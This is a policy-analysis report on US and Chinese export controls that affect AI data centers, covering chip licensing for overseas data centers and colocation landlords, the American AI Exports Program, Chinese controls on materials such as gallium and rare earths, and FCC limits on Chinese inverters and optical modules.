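
Among AI developers, Anthropic supported the Diffusion Rule in April 2025 and suggested letting buyers get fewer chips without a license. It wanted countries with strong safeguards to be able to get more chips through agreements with Washington. OpenAI had proposed keeping the rule's three tiers of countries but admitting more countries to the top one. Both companies compete with Chinese developers and need large numbers of chips, so strict controls serve their commercial interests. But Anthropic also stopped serving companies with majority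 Chinese ownership in September 2025, and an executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Investors and lenders have less say in who uses a data center, but they can lose money if its chips sit idle or its tenants have to leave. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) describes overlapping rules on investment, data, exports and supply chains. A bank can also face legal risk because General Prohibition 10, the EAR's ban on dealing in goods involved in a violation, covers financing those goods as well as selling, storing and servicing them. Morgan Lewis warns that the ban can apply to a lender that knows of a problem.

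### What a landlord can see

Many data centers belong to landlords that rent space, power and cooling to several tenants, an arrangement called colocation. Shah and Feldman (2026) estimate in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity.

The tenant usually owns the servers and keeps them in a locked cage or private room. The landlord knows who signed the lease, how much electricity the tenant uses and when trucks arrive, but it doesn't normally have a login to the servers. If the tenant is a cloud company, its customers may be resellers with customers of their own, and none of them appears in the lease. Tenants also expect the landlord to keep their presence confidential.

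That secrecy can harm tenants too. Shah and Feldman describe American and Chinese companies renting space in the same buildings, sometimes one rack apart, and warn that a technician with regular access could plant a spying device or replace a part. They urge AI developers to find out who their neighbors are, which would give landlords a commercial reason to check. But empty space is scarce in Southeast Asia, so a landlord can usually find another tenant that asks fewer questions. A 2024 Commerce Department proposal, now effectively dead, would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it would not have applied to landlords that only rent out space.

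### A leased hall in Osaka

Suppose a Japanese landlord leases a hall in Osaka to an Australian cloud company, which installs 1,500 H200s. In January 2027 the cloud company wants to rent 800 of them to the Tokyo subsidiary of an AI developer in Shenzhen. None of the companies needs a license because of the location or the cloud company's nationality. But the subsidiary's share of the computing power is

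800 × 15,832 = 12.7 million TPP,

which exceeds the 12 million limit for companies with Chinese parents.

The chips are already in Osaka, so the manufacturer has nothing left to ship, and BIS requires a license from "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer." The cloud company is the natural applicant because it owns the servers and decides who uses them, but the wording doesn't clearly exclude the landlord, who owns the building. A lease can settle who does the work and who pays for a mistake, but it can't stop BIS from pursuing either company.

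| Task | Who is best placed | What the contracts should require |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the servers | Manufacturer | Give the cloud company each server's classification and TPP |
| License the first shipment, if needed | Exporter | The cloud company discloses its planned customers before the order |
| Trace customers' owners | Cloud company | Customers name their ultimate parent and report any change |
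| Add up computing power | Cloud company | Count linked sites and customers that come through resellers |
| License a change in use | Cloud company | Get the license before going over the limit, and tell the landlord |
| Watch power use and removals | Landlord | The tenant explains large changes and allows inspections |

The cloud company also has the most money at stake. If it charges $2.50 per GPU-hour, it earns about $1.46 million a month from the 800 GPUs. The servers and their network need about 1.1 megawatts, for which the landlord earns $168,000 a month at $150 per kilowatt. The landlord therefore has little reason to pay for a detailed investigation of the cloud company's customers.

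If BIS refuses the license, the cloud company can stay under the limit by renting the subsidiary only 757 GPUs, assuming it has no other Chinese customers. This would cost it $78,000 a month, about 5 percent of the contract. A customer that needed several thousand GPUs would probably leave, and the cloud company would still owe rent on the hall. WilmerHale's *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026) advises companies to define the outcome they are contracting for and everything it depends on. An export license is one of those dependencies, so the contract should include a deadline for getting it and a rule about who pays rent if it doesn't arrive.

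Morgan Lewis' *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance* recommends that an equipment lease state when the parties will choose the equipment and who will give exporters the information and commitments they need. Because a Chinese customer may be unable to sign a clause accepting that US law applies to it, Morgan Lewis suggests that each side instead promise to give the other the accurate information it needs to comply with whatever laws may apply. However, the parties may later disagree about what they promised to disclose.

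A signed statement isn't enough if other facts contradict it. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to pay about $140 million for sales to a Chinese military university. According to Morgan Lewis, it was the first settlement of its kind based on an exporter's awareness that a violation was highly probable. If the landlord in Osaka learns that the Shenzhen company is using 1,200 GPUs without a license, the landlord can't safely rely on the cloud company's promise and keep servicing the servers.

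### Estimates of lost sales

The most alarming forecasts assume a much wider ban than the one in force. In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group, in a study commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association, estimated that ending all American chip sales to China would cost American companies 37 percent of their revenue within a few years. The study started with the companies' Chinese sales and assumed that foreign competitors would take them over. ITIF, which receives part of its funding from technology companies, modeled a similar cutoff in 2025. It estimated that companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year and cut research spending by about a quarter, because they pay for research out of revenue.

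In 2024, researchers with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York measured the effects of controls already imposed by comparing American suppliers of newly restricted Chinese companies with similar firms that had no such customers. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 percent relative to the market, a combined loss of roughly $130 billion. Their revenue and employment also fell, and the researchers found little sign that they had replaced the lost customers. This is the most independent of the three estimates, but the fall in share prices partly reflects investors' fears about future controls.

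Supporters of strict controls reply that a canceled sale costs little when another customer is waiting. If Nvidia can make only a limited number of chips and American buyers want them all, a chip that doesn't go to China goes to one of them. This argument, which was the reasoning behind the GAIN AI Act, is good for products that can be sold in any market. It didn't work for the H20, because Nvidia had designed that chip for China and couldn't easily sell it elsewhere. The maker of a standard chiller can replace a canceled sale while American builders have long waiting lists, but would lose revenue once demand slowed.

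Official estimates of the compliance work are lower. BIS has generally estimated that a license application takes 29.4 minutes to prepare, so the 100 additional applications it expected under the January 2026 rule would take the whole industry 49 hours. That covers the form, but not the laboratory tests, customer screening and legal advice the application also requires. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, expected limits on remote access to create more compliance work for operators in Southeast Asia. A local operator with one hall can't spread the cost of that work over many sites, as large cloud companies can.

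None of these estimates separates switches, cooling or power equipment from chips. Applying their results to a control on pumps would probably overstate the harm to American companies' research and understate how quickly Chinese suppliers could take over.

### Promoting the exports that BIS controls

While BIS restricts AI exports, another part of the Commerce Department promotes them. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) invited consortia of American companies to apply between April and June 2026. Each consortium had to offer a complete package, from hardware and data-center services to models, security and applications. Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for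 Pre-Set Consortia*, American officials then present the approved packages to foreign customers as standing offers.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia on November 16. Salesforce, a business-software company, leads one of them. Its package runs on its own cloud system and includes data management, AI agents and models from Salesforce and other developers.

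Approval under the American AI Exports Program gives a consortium help from American diplomats, faster license reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, but not a license or a buyer. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* lists export-control and end-use safeguards among the selection criteria. According to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), the program also excludes Chinese companies and technologies. If officials apply that exclusion to every component, consortia will have trouble finding enough optical modules and transformers.

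The full-package requirement suits large cloud and software companies better than it suits a firm that makes only switches or cooling units, because that firm has to join someone else's consortium. A second phase, which opened for applications on November 30, could be more useful to equipment makers because it lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering the whole package.

BIS released its remote-access rule the same day the department named the consortia. An approved consortium selling AI servers to a Malaysian-owned data center now needs a license because of the risk of diversion, and the program promises faster review of the application. The two policies can work together if the consortium has already documented its customers and safeguards, but they conflict if officials judge success by speed, because complicated ownership takes time to check. *It's Not too Late to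 Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the program could end up "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway."

Larger deals also continue outside the program. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says a November agreement will allow exports of tens of billions of dollars of advanced chips to Qatar.

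### The draft rule of March 2026

In early March 2026, Reuters reported that American officials were considering a new worldwide system for AI chip exports. Foreign buyers of 200,000 chips or more might have had to invest in American AI data centers or provide security guarantees, while smaller orders would have faced lighter conditions. The Commerce Department denied that it was returning to the Diffusion Rule. It had already sent a draft to the White House for review, and withdrew it later that month.

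Two hundred thousand GB300 processors would fill about 2,800 racks and draw more than 330 megawatts, so the investment condition would have applied to only a few national projects and very large companies. It resembled the United Arab Emirates' 2025 promise to finance American data centers at least as large as its own.

Such a condition could appeal to American landlords and equipment makers, because foreign money would build more sites in the United States. Chip designers and cloud companies would have to wait for governments to agree on the investment before closing a sale. The security benefit is also doubtful, because a buyer can pay for a data center in Texas and still rent chips in Asia to a Chinese military contractor. The draft's withdrawal spared companies those negotiations but left them without a general replacement for the Diffusion Rule until November.

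### Which arrangements companies accept

Companies follow numerical limits quickly, though they also design around them. Nvidia changed its Chinese chips each time BIS changed the limits, and the cloud company in Osaka would have an easy choice between 800 GPUs and 757. When a rule is unclear, the least cautious supplier benefits. After BIS extended the foreign direct product rule for Huawei in August 2020, Western Digital and Toshiba stopped selling it hard drives. Seagate, the only other large maker, decided that the rule didn't cover its drives and sold Huawei 7.4 million of them for $1.1 billion. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, which BIS estimated was more than twice its profit on the sales. Clear guidance in 2020 might have prevented the violation and would have protected the two competitors that gave up the business.

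Companies have accepted closer supervision when trusted status brought them something valuable. Microsoft agreed to strict security conditions in the Emirates and in September 2025 received licenses for GPUs equivalent to 60,400 A100s. But companies also need to believe the status will last. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the Validated End User approvals that Samsung and SK Hynix relied on to supply their Chinese factories, and it later replaced them with annual permission. A data-center operator deciding whether to open its customer records to BIS would have reason to ask for a longer commitment.

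A safe harbor would protect a company from penalties if it completed specified checks and reported what it found. BIS's May 2025 guidance recommends checks but promises no such protection, and Morgan Lewis notes that many judgments about risk will turn out to be wrong. A narrow safe harbor for landlords could require them to verify the tenant's identity, compare its power use with the lease and report unexplained removals of servers. They would lose the protection if they ignored evidence of a violation. The landlord in Osaka could meet these requirements without logging in to any servers, and the cloud company would remain responsible for knowing who logs in.

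## China's export controls on data-center materials and parts

Chinese companies supply most of the world's gallium, refined rare earths and battery graphite, all of which are used in modern data-center parts. China requires licenses to export these materials and has at times banned sales of some of them to the United States. It suspended its broadest restrictions in November 2025 and has extended the suspensions into January 2027. Meanwhile, the United States has begun to restrict Chinese equipment in American facilities, for a different reason than it restricts chip exports.

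### How China's licensing works

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. Detailed regulations and a single list of about 700 dual-use items followed four years later. To apply for a license to export a listed item, an exporter sends the Ministry of Commerce the sales contract, a technical description, and a certificate in which the end user promises not to pass the item on without permission. The ministry has 45 working days to decide. A license normally covers one buyer for up to a year, but exporters with approved compliance systems can get a general license for up to three years. An unlisted item can also need a license if the exporter knows, or should know, that it could endanger China's national security or help a terrorist or a weapons program.

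The ministry keeps two lists of foreign buyers. Chinese companies generally may not sell dual-use items to anyone on the control list. To sell these items to a buyer on the milder watch list, they need an individual license and must submit a risk assessment. In February 2026 the ministry put 20 Japanese organizations, including Subaru, on the watch list because it could not verify the end users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Both lists are narrower than the US Entity List because they concern only dual-use items, so a Chinese company can still sell an ordinary transformer to an American company on the control list.

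The 2024 regulations also let the ministry control goods made abroad with Chinese dual-use items or technology. It used this power for rare earths in October 2025, in the first Chinese rule of its kind, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). A foreign company would have needed a Chinese license to export certain magnets and other listed products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. For example, a $100 magnet made in Germany would have needed a license if it contained ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The usual US threshold is 25 percent, which would be $25 of controlled American content in the same magnet.

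### Where the materials end up

The shares in the table are approximate, and the last column applies to an ordinary commercial buyer in the United States.

| Material | Use in a data center | China's share of world supply | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power transistors; lasers for short optical links | 99% of primary production | License since August 2023; ban suspended |
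| Germanium | Core of optical fiber | 60% | License since August 2023; ban suspended |
| Indium phosphide | Lasers for longer optical links | 70% of refined indium | License since February 2025 |
| Dysprosium, terbium | Heat-resistant magnets in some pump and fan motors | More than 90% of rare-earth refining | License since April 2025 |
| Yttrium | Coatings inside gas turbines | More than 90% of rare-earth refining | License since April 2025 |
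| Erbium | Amplifiers for fiber links between sites | More than 90% of rare-earth refining | October 2025 control suspended |
| Graphite | Battery anodes | More than 90% of anode material | License since December 2023; stricter checks suspended |
| Lithium-ion cells | Backup power | More than 75% | October 2025 control suspended |

A data center uses very little of some of these materials, so higher prices matter much less than a refused license. A gallium-nitride transistor, for example, has a thin active layer on a silicon wafer. If the layer is 5 micrometers thick and covers a wafer 200 millimeters across, it contains about

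314 cm² × 0.0005 cm × 6.1 g/cm³ × 0.83 = 0.8 grams of gallium.

Even if the factory wastes 90% of the gallium it buys, it needs only 8 grams per wafer, which cost $8 at $1,000 per kilogram. A tenfold price increase would add $72 to a wafer that holds hundreds of transistors. Without gallium, the manufacturer would have to redesign the power supply around silicon or silicon carbide. Designers can also replace permanent-magnet motors with induction motors, which need no rare earths but are usually bulkier and less efficient.

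The October 2025 battery rule covered cells that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram. Most backup batteries store less than that, so Chinese companies could have kept selling them to American data centers. But the rule also covered graphite anodes, high-grade lithium iron phosphate and equipment for making batteries, which would have made it harder for foreign factories to produce their own.

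### Suspended until January

In October 2025, China announced export controls on five more rare earths, including erbium, as well as on batteries, industrial diamonds and foreign-made goods. The announcement came ten days after the US Affiliates Rule, which extended American restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already subject to them. Most of the Chinese controls were due to start in November or December, but Beijing suspended them for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

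On November 9, 2026, a day before that suspension was due to end, the ministry extended it to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The American suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on the same date.

China has also suspended the ban it imposed in December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. Under that ban, Chinese companies could not in principle sell gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to American buyers, and graphite exports faced stricter checks. On November 24, 2026, the ministry extended the suspension to January 27, 2027 (People's Daily Online, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The ordinary license requirements still apply. Global Times reports that the ban on dual-use exports to US military users also continues,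 so a Chinese supplier cannot knowingly sell gallium for a Pentagon data center.

### Effects on prices and shipments

The best evidence of harm comes from other industries. China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths in April 2025, and in May it exported 1,238 tons of rare-earth magnets, 74 percent less than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car factory for a week because it ran short of magnets. Exports recovered to more than 6,000 tons in August, after the ministry processed more applications, so licensing delays caused much of the damage.

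Yttrium supplies were disrupted for longer. Reuters reported in late 2025 that China had shipped 17 tons of yttrium products to the United States in the eight months after licensing began, down from 333 tons in the previous eight. By then, the European price of yttrium oxide had risen that year from about $6 to $270 per kilogram, while the Chinese price stayed near $7. Growing world demand would have raised both prices, so the gap is good evidence that the controls caused most of the increase. The price of germanium outside China also rose, from a little over $1,000 per kilogram in early 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025, according to the Financial Times.

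China's controls are also evaded. Between December 2024 and April 2025, the United States imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides, which make cable insulation less flammable, from Thailand and Mexico. Reuters found that this exceeded the total from those two countries over nearly all of the previous three years. Neither country mines much antimony, so at least some of it probably came from China despite the ban.

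There is less evidence about data centers. The clearest case is AXT, a California company that makes indium phosphide wafers in Beijing, many of them for lasers in data-center links. In January 2026, AXT said it had received fewer export permits than expected and cut its revenue estimate for the previous quarter from $27–30 million to about $23 million. This case shows a delay at one supplier, but not how many optical modules arrived late or whether any data center opened late as a result.

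The yttrium shortage could also affect data centers, because some AI sites generate their own power with gas turbines. But turbine manufacturers also supply power companies and airlines, so the trade figures can't show how much of the shortage reached AI developers. American data-center construction kept growing through 2025, which suggests that stockpiles and substitutes covered most needs.

### Chinese power equipment in America

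The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before a company can import or sell them. As Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains, new models of covered equipment can't get this authorization, but models that already have it stay legal.

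On July 28, 2026, the FCC added foreign-made power inverters, which turn direct current from batteries or solar panels into alternating current. Security officials feared that foreign firms could "turn off the inverters or use them to collect and exfiltrate data," according to the FCC (2026). The original definition was broad enough to cover much of a data center's power equipment. On August 20, the FCC (2026) limited it to inverters that can both send power to the grid and connect to a network. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks ordinary uninterruptible power supplies and rectifiers are now less likely to be covered.

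An inverter that only supplies the building during a power cut is outside the restriction. A similar foreign-made model that lets the operator sell battery power to the grid needs special approval if it has a network connection. Operators who want to use their backup batteries for both purposes have to check each model.

Executive Order 14420, which President Trump signed on August 26, could affect more equipment. It lets the Energy Department block purchases of certain equipment for the bulk-power system, the high-voltage part of the grid, from suppliers tied to designated foreign entities. Davis Wright Tremaine lists transformers, large batteries and generators among the goods that data-center developers should check. Unlike the FCC's inverter restriction, the order also lets the department set conditions on equipment already installed, according to Utility Dive. The department has until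 December 24, 2026 to publish rules defining which countries, companies and equipment are covered (McGuireWoods, 2026). Transformers that connect a large campus to the transmission grid seem more likely to be covered than the smaller ones inside its buildings.

### The draft ban on optical modules

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese optical modules. Officials wanted to stop Chinese firms from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service, according to the Reuters story in Gulf Times, *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). They hoped to publish the ban by the end of the year but could still change or shelve it. Chinese optical suppliers lost $19.1 billion of market value, according to the headline of Li (2026), *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*.

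Chinese companies make about two-thirds of the world's optical modules. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American cloud companies might also bear the cost of an FCC ban on new Chinese models. Existing models would have stayed legal, but AI clusters move to faster modules every few years, so the ban would soon have affected most purchases.

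According to *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026), the modules had avoided the FCC's latest equipment rule as of mid-September. The draft ban had not become law, though officials could still adopt it separately. The modules are still partly restricted, because the FCC now refuses to authorize new devices with "logic-bearing" parts, such as chips, from certain companies on the Covered List. BTW Media notes that optical modules can count as such parts. A new switch with a Huawei module may therefore be barred, but it may still be eligible if the module comes from Innolight, a large Chinese maker not named on the July list.

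### Sabotage and spying

To justify barring American companies from exporting chillers to China, an official has to show that Chinese data centers would struggle without them, whereas the case for keeping Chinese inverters out of the United States requires showing that someone could misuse them after installation. These arguments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same product. For example, China's strength in optical modules makes an American export control nearly useless but gives American officials more reason to worry about imports. The United States can also restrict its own imports without persuading Germany or Japan to do the same.

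The fear of sabotage is credible for inverters. In November 2024, during a commercial dispute, some American owners found that their Chinese-made Deye inverters had been disabled remotely. A hostile government that could do this to many large inverters at once might destabilize the grid. If servers encrypt their traffic, optical modules are a less obvious spying tool because they carry only scrambled data. But encryption wouldn't stop a compromised module from shutting down during a training run. Busbars and plain copper cables can't be used for spying or remote sabotage.

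The FCC's inverter restriction has motives besides security. It applies to producers from every foreign country, including allies, and officials also cited the lack of a secure American supply chain. US-based companies accounted for only 7 percent of US inverter shipments in 2020, according to projectfinance.law's *Foreign Inverter Ban*. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls the FCC's actions "security-driven industrial policy." The CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, estimates that the year's Covered List actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years.

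### Does dependence on each other prevent wider controls?

The two countries depend closely on each other for optical modules. A module may contain Chinese gallium or indium and an American signal processor, pass through a Chinese assembly plant, and end up in a Microsoft data center. Either government can interrupt this chain, but its own companies would lose sales or supplies.

Mutual dependence did not stop the United States from tightening its chip controls in December 2024, or China from banning gallium sales a day later. It seems to have had more effect on the broader measures of autumn 2025. The Affiliates Rule lasted about six weeks, most of China's October measures never took effect, and both governments have extended the truce. The United States introduced its remote-access rule on November 19, 2026, and China threatened countermeasures, but five days later China renewed the suspension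 of its gallium ban. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes the renewal as an effort to avoid escalation.

Dependence on Chinese parts may also restrain the US government even when China makes no threat. The FCC narrowed its inverter restriction after three weeks and left optical modules out of its September rule. Officials may have feared Chinese retaliation, but the cost to American builders was a sufficient reason by itself.

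This restraint appears to be best at preventing sudden, broad cutoffs. It has not removed the US chip controls or China's licensing of dysprosium and yttrium, and it will weaken as each country finds other suppliers. For now, a US ban on exporting pumps or transformers to China would do Chinese operators little harm and would give Beijing a reason to let the suspensions lapse in January.
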